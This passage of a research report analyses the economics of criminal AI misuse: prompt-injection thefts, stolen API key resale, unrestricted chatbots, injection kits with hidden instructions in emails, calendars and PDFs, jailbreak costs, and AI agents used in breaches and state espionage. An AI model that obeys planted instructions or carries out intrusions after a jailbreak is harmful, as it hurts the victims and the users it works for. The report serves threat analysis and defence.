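| Codex add-on, mid-2026 | Succeeded | No, ordinary code read the tokens | Login tokens of an unknown number of users |
| $3 licence page, July 2026 | Attempted | Only in Zscaler's tests | None known |
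| File in Downloads folder, October 2026 | Attempted | Yes, until security software intervened | None |
| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | Succeeded | No, the extension contained malware | Computer and user details |

Planted text misled a model in only two of the six successful cases, Cline and Grok. In both, the agent read whatever strangers posted in public and acted on it without asking anyone, so the attacker, unlike the sender of a planted email, didn't have to wait for a user to make the right request. In the profit formula, *a* was close to one reading per placement, and the attacker could quickly see whether the attempt had worked.

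Both agents also gave attackers a way to get something valuable. Cline's bug-sorting agent only needed to read reports and attach labels, but it could run commands in a system from which an attacker could get the publishing tokens. Bankrbot could sign transfers.

Thieves have succeeded without a ready way to sell what they stole, but having one matters for profit. Bankrbot delivered tokens that the thief could immediately exchange for other currencies. Stolen logins for AI accounts also have buyers, which may explain why so much malware searches for those logins. Cline's attacker had an access token they could have used to spread malware to thousands of computers, but apparently earned nothing from it.

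Most of the thieves got in by older methods, such as a stolen publishing token, a tampered package or a break-in to a control panel, as Allodi and colleagues' model of work-averse attackers would predict. Even the Cline attacker, who used prompt injection, copied a researcher's method. Thieves who used ordinary code avoided the refusals, blocked runs and useless results that limited the AI searches in the Nx attack. The Codex add-on kept stealing for about a month, while the infected versions of Nx stayed online for only five hours. The add-on probably lasted longer because it also did what its users had installed it to do.

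## What do criminal markets sell, and what do the prices show?

Criminals sell stolen access to language models, chatbots advertised as having no safety rules, and kits that write planted instructions to attack agents. Stolen access sells in large amounts, and some victims have received bills of nearly a million dollars. People have paid for the chatbots too, though some sellers took the money and delivered nothing. The kits are newer, and there is no public evidence yet of a theft committed with one.

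### How thieves find keys and open servers

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes more than 85,000 requests that intruders with stolen credentials sent to models on Amazon's cloud, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. Sysdig estimated that the maximum an account could lose was over $46,000 a day with a Claude 2 model and over $100,000 a day with the newer Claude 3 Opus.

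Developers bill the owner of an API key by the token, a small piece of text. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit on usage and send the bill only at the end of the billing period, so the owner may notice the theft late.

Some owners publish their keys by accident. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) reports that over 5,000 GitHub repositories and about 3,000 live websites exposed ChatGPT API keys in their code. Other owners lose keys to infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login tokens from a computer. Criminals give away some of the stolen data to attract paying subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one free sample, released in August 2026, containing data from 5,871 infected computers. Okta, which sells login security, found 24 AI keys that still worked, about one for every 245 computers. It also found 164 unexpired tokens that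 could let a thief into someone's Anthropic account without a password. A free sample may understate what sellers hold, because they have a reason to keep the best data for paying customers.

Companies that run models on their own servers sometimes leave them open to the internet. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe how criminals sell access to such servers. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, set up decoy model servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners first searched the internet for open servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers linked to a website called silver.inc tested which models each server offered and how well they answered. The website sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

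The security company GreyNoise also logged 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Such counts show that an open model server is unlikely to go unnoticed for long, but not how many thieves there are, because one scanner can produce thousands of sessions.

### How sellers turn a key into a cheap subscription

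Sellers usually give customers access to a model through stolen keys and rarely hand over the keys themselves. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", websites that pass customers' requests to the real model by rotating through a pool of keys. Customers buy credit from the website, often through Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Many transfer stations run on one of two free programs, so they cost little to set up. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, a transfer station was using a key within minutes of the key's exposure.

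Many of the customers are ordinary developers who want to save money. Others live in countries such as China and Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models, or have lost their accounts for breaking the rules. Sysdig traced one user of a stolen account to a degree project at a Russian university. The size of the market is therefore a poor measure of how much crime people commit with the models they buy.

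Some cheap access also comes from new-customer credits rather than stolen keys. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that pooled accounts holding the $100 credit that Amazon gives new cloud customers. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A status page that its operators left open by mistake showed 881 users, 872 of them active. This is one of the few direct customer counts in this market, and it comes from a small seller. Okta believes the Chinese-language services are much larger.

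Another reseller, CloseRouter, appears in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), which summarises the security company Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums. CloseRouter offered the model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. Anyone can download and run GLM because it is an open-weight model, so the low price alone doesn't prove theft.

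The last column of the table below shows how much each seller would collect for model usage that would cost $1 million at official prices.

| Seller | Apparent source of access | Price as a share of the official one | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | Open servers | 40–60% | $400,000–600,000 |
| Poison Claude | Free credit for new accounts | 5–15% | $50,000–150,000 |
| CloseRouter | Unknown | About 5%, for one model | About $50,000 |

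A victim's bill therefore doesn't show how much the thief earned. Okta lists three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at another, and $25,000 for a software architect. Unit 42 also reports charges of nearly $1 million, possibly for the same victim. At Poison Claude's prices, a thief would have made at most $150,000 from a loss of that size. Typical losses are probably much smaller than these, since these are cases that somebody thought worth reporting.

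Even so, stolen access is an attractive business under the profit formula. Searching for keys is cheap, and the theft doesn't depend on a model following a planted instruction. The thief can sell access directly, without needing money mules to empty a bank account. One key can serve many customers at once until the owner notices or the account reaches a spending limit. A low limit would reduce the value of each theft (V) without any change to the model.

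### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented sellers belong to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US court in December 2024 and later named four, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group took customers' keys from public sources and used them to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. Some members built tools to bypass the safeguards. Others sold these tools and the stolen access, often at several price levels, to users who mostly made sexual images and images of celebrities.

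These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft's amended complaint cites specific evidence linking the Iranian defendant to a website, repositories for a tool called de3u, and stolen keys. The claims about the group's size are much weaker. An anonymous person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one service had over 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts might run to millions of dollars. Several people who wrote to the lawyers were probably members of the group trying to blame one another.

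The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft considers the case a powerful deterrent. The reaction suggests that these sellers feared exposure, which raises the expected penalty in the profit formula. But silver.inc was still operating when Cohen and Fogel published their report almost a year later, so the case did not deter everyone.

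### Stolen keys as fuel for other attacks

Some criminals now use stolen access to language models to run hacking tools. Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering MONST3R-AI, a program that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer enters stolen API keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending cap and supplies a list of targets. The seller doesn't have to host a model, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but these figures come from the program's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify them.

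In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the complete instructions for another attack agent when its operators sent them to a Symantec decoy, thinking it was a real model (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The agent was supposed to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The decoy only recorded the request, so the capture doesn't show how well the agent works or whether it has had any victims.

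Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators tried to run hacking tools or a modified coding agent on its decoys between March and May 2026.

Stolen keys and open servers save attackers money, but their main attraction may be that they hide the attacker's identity and let the attacker move to another account if the provider bans one. In Carlini and colleagues' test of a bank transfer, the model cost about $3 to run. Access at 10% of the official price would have cut this to about 30 cents, and a stolen key would have saved only another 30 cents.

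### Chatbots without rules

In 2023, sellers began to advertise chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT that would supposedly write malware or scam emails without refusing. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), named after its term for malicious applications of language models, was the first large study of these chatbots. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 25 that advertised such services. The 25 listings came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services. The researchers also found 198 similar projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people share chatbots.

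The sellers used models built by others in every case where the researchers could identify the underlying model. Some services passed requests to OpenAI's models, in several cases with a jailbreak added. Others used open models without safety training. Prices ranged from $5 to $199 a month. Lin and colleagues call these prices cheap compared with a computer worm on sale for $399. But the worm was finished malware, while a chatbot's customer still has to produce something that works.

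The researchers' most valuable evidence is a record of payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used for sales. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, and these addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The researchers say the amounts matched the service's prices. However, the advertised price was €109 a month, while the 27 bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 ether payments only $27, so it is hard to estimate the number of subscribers from the total.

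The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Other buyers complained of the same thing. WormGPT's income is therefore good evidence that people wanted an unrestricted chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot helped anyone commit a crime.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services the team had obtained still worked. Three of the others had failed because OpenAI retired the models they depended on. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so counting advertisements would have shown almost no decline.

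The 2026 market looks much the same. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes most products as thin layers over commercial or open models. WormGPT's creator closed it in 2023, but new sellers keep using the name for products that share none of its code. Some of these run on Grok or the open model Mixtral. Basic membership of the smaller services starts at a few dozen dollars, and the most elaborate systems can cost thousands. The chatbot KawaiiGPT is free or nearly free. Rapid7 warns that these prices are only indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

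Some demand remains. Pogorelec reports that a breach of a service called WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. Some of them may have used a free tier or paid only once, but even if only a small share were paying customers, there would be many more of them than the 84 payments in 2023 suggest.

Sellers of these chatbots have to compete with free and nearly free alternatives. A criminal can jailbreak an ordinary account, buy a stolen one, or run an open-weight model on a rented server, where no provider checks requests. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that most criminals who had adopted AI used mainstream products instead of ones built for crime. Beginners got little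 out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. They describe these findings as early, and coding agents have improved quickly since.

Bitsight found that mentions of criminal chatbot brands such as WormGPT fell by 8.7% between February and August 2026, while mentions of phishing on the same forums fell by 8.5%. A drop of this size doesn't show that criminals are losing interest in chatbots, any more than it shows that they are giving up phishing.

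### Kits for planting instructions

Sellers have also begun to offer tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for programs that generate four kinds of bait.

| Product | Where the instruction goes | What the thief is counting on |
|---|---|---|
| Email generator | White text on a white background | A mail assistant that reads the whole message |
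| PDF generator | Hidden text or the file's internal data | An agent that scans attachments |
| Calendar generator | The agenda of a meeting invitation | An assistant that summarises the calendar |
| Web page generator | Page code, tiny text or an image description | A browsing agent that reads the page or an advert on it |

Some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it, so an assistant could read the text without any action by the user. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation contained hidden instructions to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

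The other products are cruder. The PDF generator put one instruction in a part of the file that, according to Proofpoint, an agent might not process. The file passed a check by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many malware scanners, because it contained nothing harmful except the planted sentence. Job applicants use the same trick of white text on a white background for free.

Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works. Proofpoint sells email security, which gives it a motive to stress new threats, yet it reported seeing little use. Bitsight reports that combined forum mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting models to tools rose by 67% in its study period.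 The first and last are everyday topics for programmers, so injection may account for only a small part of the rise.

### Jobs and doubts on the forums

Criminal forums also carry job offers. These give a different view of demand from sellers' advertisements, which cost almost nothing to post, because a recruiter is at least proposing to spend money. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more forum members have offered to hire or work with people who can use AI for them. Several regular recruiters advertised for prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for models. Sophos doesn't say whether anyone was hired.

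Many forum members are skeptical of AI tools. Some told fellow members to rely on their own skills, and some doubted Anthropic's account of what its Claude Mythos Preview model could do. Others worried that AI would take away paid work such as writing malware, so they presumably think the tools are of some use.

Sophos did not test most of the products it saw, and forum posts need checking. In April 2026, for example, a forum's administrator described PolyEngine, a program for hiding malware from antivirus software, and claimed to have used Claude Code to improve it. Someone else had posted an almost identical description on X a day earlier, with a link to the code.

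What criminals discuss may also differ from what they do. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. Most of the discussion of AI concerned tools and techniques. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 records. People may discuss their thefts less openly than their tools. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that getting paid is often the hard part, and making text easier to produce does little to solve that problem.

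### What a price can and cannot show

Advertised prices are the easiest market evidence to collect, but they show only what a seller hopes to get. A forum advertisement for a $150 subscription looks the same whether the product has no customers or a thousand. Payment records, leaked customer lists and victims' bills are much better evidence because they show that somebody used or paid for the product. Such evidence has become public for stolen access and unrestricted chatbots, but not for injection kits.

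Buyers may also not get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared answers from three popular resellers of model access with answers from the official services. Of 24 resold models, 11 failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, the real Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while the versions sold under its name scored about 37%. Such tests can't prove which model a seller is using, and the three resellers may not be typical. But if a seller substitutes a cheaper model, part of the apparent discount comes from selling a worse product.

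Okta describes a simpler fraud, in which a vendor asked $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely claimed it would become a paid membership after the free trial. The vendor had already been banned from a well-known criminal forum for cheating customers. Such fraud also hurts honest sellers, because buyers who can't tell them from cheats will pay everyone less. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that some vendors of AI logins advertise round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, which may be a response to this problem.

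A low price can result from easy supply or weak demand, and we can tell which only from the quantity sold. Stolen access is cheap, but the bills and constant scanning show heavy use, so supply must be plentiful. If providers made keys harder to steal, we would expect prices to rise before sales collapsed. Chatbots without rules are cheap mainly because the alternatives are so good, so a falling price for them could mean that criminals are getting more help from AI overall, through ordinary models.

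The price of injection kits is harder to interpret. Suppose a customer uses a kit to send 100,000 emails a month. At the 2008 price of spam delivery, sending them would cost about $8, bringing the monthly total, including the kit, to about $158. A single $1,000 theft every six months would cover that. If the kits reliably produced even one such theft a month, sellers should be able to charge several times as much.

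Sellers charge only $150, which suggests that buyers expect less, but the price could be low for other reasons. The product is mostly text, so a customer could copy it in the first month and then cancel, and rival sellers could quickly imitate it. A kit could also work even if its seller rents it out instead of using it. Hughes and colleagues note that cybercriminals have long found it profitable to sell services to one another, and a seller who collects subscriptions can leave the thefts, and much of the risk of arrest, to the customers.

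## How do criminals use jailbreaks, and what do safeguards cost them?

Criminals jailbreak models to get help with crimes such as writing malware and breaking into companies' servers. Records from attackers' computers show that jailbreaking usually takes little time or effort. The attacker's skill and the victim's defences seem to affect the outcome more than the model's refusals do. A criminal who can't get past a refusal can download an open-weight model instead, which limits the value of a jailbreak.

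### What attackers' prompt logs contain

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a log of prompts on the user's computer. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected many of these logs from attackers' machines. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes three kinds of use. Some people had a model write malicious software, and others used one to expand an existing criminal operation. A third group looked for security flaws, often to collect bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws.

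Most of these people got the model to help without sophisticated techniques, whichever product they used. The refusals that did occur achieved little. One attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Another model refused to help someone flood websites with traffic, but only after the attacker had the tools. The logs are weaker evidence about the third group, because many bug hunters probably break no law. A model that helps them may be working as its developer intended. According to Talos, the main difficulty for safeguards is that attackers and legitimate testers ask for the same things.

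Skilled users got far more from the same models than novices did. Novices produced malware that worked but did little, and they could not improve it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network in May 2026. The agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products, each on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

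### 600,000 card records for under $18,000

The security company Gambit recovered a server that an attacker had used against online retailers, making it possible to estimate what such a campaign costs. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the attacker launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September 2026 and got into at least 27 companies, some more deeply than others. Over the whole campaign, which began in July, two companies lost at least 600,000 unexpired card records.

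The attacker used three open-source agent programs. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two ran on the open-weight models GLM and DeepSeek. The third, Hermes, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, managed the campaign and attacked some targets itself. The attacker typed 1,951 prompts, only a few per target. If each prompt took two minutes, that would be about 65 hours of work to attack hundreds of retailers, whereas Herley's targeted attacker spent an hour on each person.

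A completed scan cost $25.46 on average, so the $25 in Gambit's title is the price of an attempt, not of a successful break-in. If each of the 105 projects needed one scan, the attacker spent about $100 on scans for every company breached. Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000. The attacker would recover that by earning two or three cents per stolen record. The attacker's income is unknown, and earning any would require buyers for the cards or a way to spend from them.

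The stolen records and the skimmers, scripts that copy card details at a shop's checkout, are the best evidence of harm. Gambit also relied partly on the agents' own reports, which could overstate their success. Sela mentions skimmers on five companies' websites, while Constantin reports 19 named victims and more than 100 other sites. The agents also destroyed some victims' data while cleaning up after themselves, which earned the attacker nothing.

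Later reports describe similar campaigns. *AI-Assisted Cybercrime Campaign Stole 737,793 Payment Card Numbers* (Ahmed, 2026) describes thefts from payment processors in Spain, Britain and Russia. *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. This hacker may be the attacker Gambit described, since both typed in Chinese and used an agent called Cairn, so those two reports should not be counted as separate campaigns.

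### An attacker who could not have done it alone

In November 2026 the security company SOCRadar described a much less skilled attacker, whom it calls BabidiGhost. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* reports that he gave an agent 1,801 orders in plain French over nine days and had trouble finding his own output files. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, and only 41, or one in 141, ended in a refusal. The model may have refused more often, because the software automatically tried to overcome refusals and the count includes only those it failed to overcome.

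He did not have to work out the jailbreak himself because a more skilled group, BlackHatSect0r, had built the toolchain. SOCRadar had documented it in September. One group can therefore do the work of defeating a model's safeguards once for many users.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely.

| Outcome | Targets |
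|---|---|
| Breached | 2 |
| Partly breached | 3 |
| Resisted | 4 |
| Scouted only | 5 |

The agent took an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from Belgian municipalities. It got in through old weaknesses, such as a weak administrator password and the insurer's outdated copy of Metabase, a data dashboard. Elsewhere, ordinary defences stopped it, including one-time login codes and lists of approved network addresses. Faisal notes in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* that a cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts.

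The agent stopped on 14 November, when the model's provider cancelled its key, although malware already on victims' computers kept contacting its control server for another day. The ban clearly interrupted the attack, but only after the thefts. SOCRadar then found a second server. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that 1,093 Metabase servers were taken over in total over four weeks, so the nine days were only a small part of the operation.

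A case from earlier in the year looks similar. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes the research group OALABS's analysis of over 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, got past most of the safeguards easily and left Claude to find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. But OALABS found no sign that he had sold the data or extorted anyone, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex*. An agent can make up for a novice's lack of hacking skill without giving him a way to make money from the breach.

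### What a jailbreak is worth

A jailbreak is worth only what it adds to the attacker's next-best option. Let R be the profit from using the restricted model, after paying for the model itself, and U the profit from the best substitute that has no effective restrictions. Let B be the cost of the bypass, n the number of bans the attacker expects and L the loss from each ban. Then

value of a jailbreak = (R − U) − B − n × L

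Gambit also studied established Russian-speaking hackers who used the coding agent Cursor in attacks on seven companies. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes Sela's informed guess that AI probably made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster", though many of the agent's commands failed at first.

Suppose a gang earns $100,000 a month without AI, a restricted model lets it do 50% more work, and an open-weight model lets it do 40% more. If profit rises in step with work, R is $150,000 and U is $140,000, so the gang earns $10,000 a month more with the restricted model than with the open-weight one.

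In another Gambit case, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican government agencies. Overcoming Claude's safeguards took about 40 minutes, according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach*. At $50 an hour, a similar bypass would cost the gang $33. If the gang also expects two bans a month and loses $500 in time and replacement accounts each time, the jailbreak is worth $8,967 a month.

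If a new open-weight model lets the gang do 49% more work, the restricted model's advantage shrinks to $1,000. After the same costs, the jailbreak would leave the gang $33 worse off than it would be without it, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

Profit may not rise in proportion to work, though. If the gang can't find more mules or buyers, faster hacking adds less to both R and U, and the difference between them shrinks too. The $500 cost of a ban may also be too high, because a stolen key is a cheap replacement. Bans can be slow, too. Thieves used a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for three weeks and consumed $600,000 in credits, according to *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026).

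### How open-weight models cap the value

Criminals gain less from jailbreaking closed models as free open-weight models improve. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Jailbreaking the best closed model therefore gives a criminal roughly a half-year lead over using an open-weight one, and almost no advantage on tasks that closed models could already do well in the spring.

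Other tests give similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because AISI used different tasks and tested the older GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In its full assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models.

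These substitutes also have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits. It refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Not all open-weight models are this compliant, and *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attacker who jailbroke a DeepSeek agent. But anyone who downloads a model can alter it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't revoke their copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also costs about half as much to run as the leading American models of the time, which raises U further.

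The retailer campaign fits this account. By CAISI's measure, the attacker's open-weight and closed models were about equally good at hacking. The attacker may have used Claude because it was better at managing the campaign, or out of habit. In either case, an attacker already running a good substitute was unlikely to put up with a difficult bypass, so getting around Claude's safeguards probably took little effort.

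The attacker reached all these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, so they could have lost access to the open-weight models there too. A criminal can avoid this risk only by running the model privately, as a suspected state-linked group has done, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). This takes some skill and powerful hardware, either rented or hijacked, so the cap is looser for a novice than for an organised gang.

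The cap is also expressed in months, which can mislead when progress is fast. If models improve more in six months than they used to in a year, a lag of the same length means a larger gap in capability. Even so, the substitutes can already do some difficult work. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

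### Who leaves logs behind

Nearly all the detailed records come from attackers who made mistakes. In April 2026, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* described a server left open by someone who had used Claude Code to support a campaign with more than 900 successful exploits. Trend Micro found the exposed files of a lone fraudster who used a jailbroken model. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* explains that Gambit discovered the Mexican case because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online.

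| Case | How researchers got the records | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies (Expert Insights) | Conversations accessible online | 195 million records |
| Bissa (The DFIR Report) | Exposed server | Credentials from some of 900+ exploited systems |
| Lone fraudster (Trend Micro) | Exposed infrastructure | 29 WordPress administrator accounts, one company breached, one cryptocurrency wallet |
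| 14 companies (Help Net Security) | Hijacked server, whose owner called in OALABS | Company data, with no known sale |
| BabidiGhost (ThreatRoundup) | Home directory open to the internet | Customer database and municipal files |

Careful criminals are less likely to leave a server open, so this sample probably overrepresents novices and can't show what share of AI-assisted crime they commit. Not all of the careless attackers are unskilled. The DFIR Report's researchers told iTnews that the Bissa operator "did not read as unsophisticated" (*Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*). Experienced gangs also use the same products. *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* (Smith, 2026) describes a financial crime group active since 2012.

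These records have a second bias, which makes safeguards look worse. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no stolen data and no victims, so researchers have little reason to look for that person's log. The cases show how often safeguards fail against people who keep trying, but not how many people give up.

Developers and their security teams depend less on attackers' mistakes, because they can watch their own services and investigate break-ins. Google's September 2026 report, which The Hacker News summarises, describes a profit-seeking group whose agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Another group, TeamPCP, steals credentials through tampered software packages, then sells them or works with extortion gangs, which gives it a way to make money that the novices lacked. *AI becomes the new weapon of choice in cybercrime* (DHInsights, 2025) cites an August 2025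 Anthropic report on a criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort hospitals, government offices and religious institutions, with ransoms sometimes above $500,000. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they can't see what people do with models on private machines.

### Do safeguards slow ordinary crime?

This evidence could mean that safeguards barely matter to ordinary criminals. The bypass in Mexico took 40 minutes, and BabidiGhost got a ready-made one. Most of the break-ins with known details used weaknesses that were already public, and an open-weight model is good enough to exploit those. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* extends the argument to models whose developers restrict who may use them, because freely available models soon catch up.

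Safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after the leading American models declined to help. A refusal that delays a criminal by 40 minutes but stops a defender during an emergency may do more harm than good.

The other reading is that safeguards add work for criminals, deter novices, create evidence and matter most where no substitute exists. They do add work, but not much for anyone who persists. The evidence on whether they deter novices is mixed. Two people with little skill got past them, but both kept trying for days, and casual would-be criminals may not. A developer could measure deterrence by counting the accounts that ask for help with a crime, are refused and never ask again.

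Logs have been useful to investigators. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the attacker in the OALABS case had asked the agent to edit his CV, which gave his name and location. But researchers found these logs on servers the attackers had used, and an agent running an open-weight model could leave similar logs there. With a closed model, the provider also has its own copy and can cut the user off. This increases the expected penalty (P in the profit formula) for criminals who use their own accounts, but much less for those who use stolen ones.

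The argument about substitutes is the strongest one for keeping safeguards on the newest models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI. Google also announced that it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. An attacker gains far more from finding such flaws before anyone else than from scanning for old ones, and half a year of AI progress could make a large difference to this work.

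If the safeguards on a new model hold, they can therefore give defenders about six months before criminals can do the same work with a downloaded model. That time helps only if software makers use the new model to find and fix flaws first and their customers install the fixes. BabidiGhost's agent got into the insurer through a flaw that had been public since 2023.

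## Which attackers are not after money?

Spies, political activists, people who want to cause mass deaths, and pranksters may attack or misuse language models without expecting to make money. The profit formula can cover some of them, since the value of a success need not be money. But it adds up gains over many victims, so it is little help in understanding an intelligence service that wants the plans of one drone, or a killer who needs to succeed only once.

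### What states have used models for

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation by a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group posed as a security firm testing defences, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

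Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian operation that automated even more of the routine work. The company links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how that system was built. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

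AI agents registered web addresses for the group, sent its phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised the group's malware, agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions, but they chose every target.

It can be hard to tell who is working for a state. Anthropic also describes the work of a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha as espionage, and two of the group's members were undergraduates. Thirteen of the group's agents collected military documents and other public material on a schedule. Others searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. The agents scouted foreign governments, but when the members broke into systems by hand, they focused on victims inside China. Anthropic says the collected material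 matched state intelligence priorities, but that doesn't prove the state ordered the work.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google also reported that a suspected Chinese group had run two agent programs against a Japanese technology firm. One of the programs kept a running record of the systems it could reach and chose its next tool by itself.

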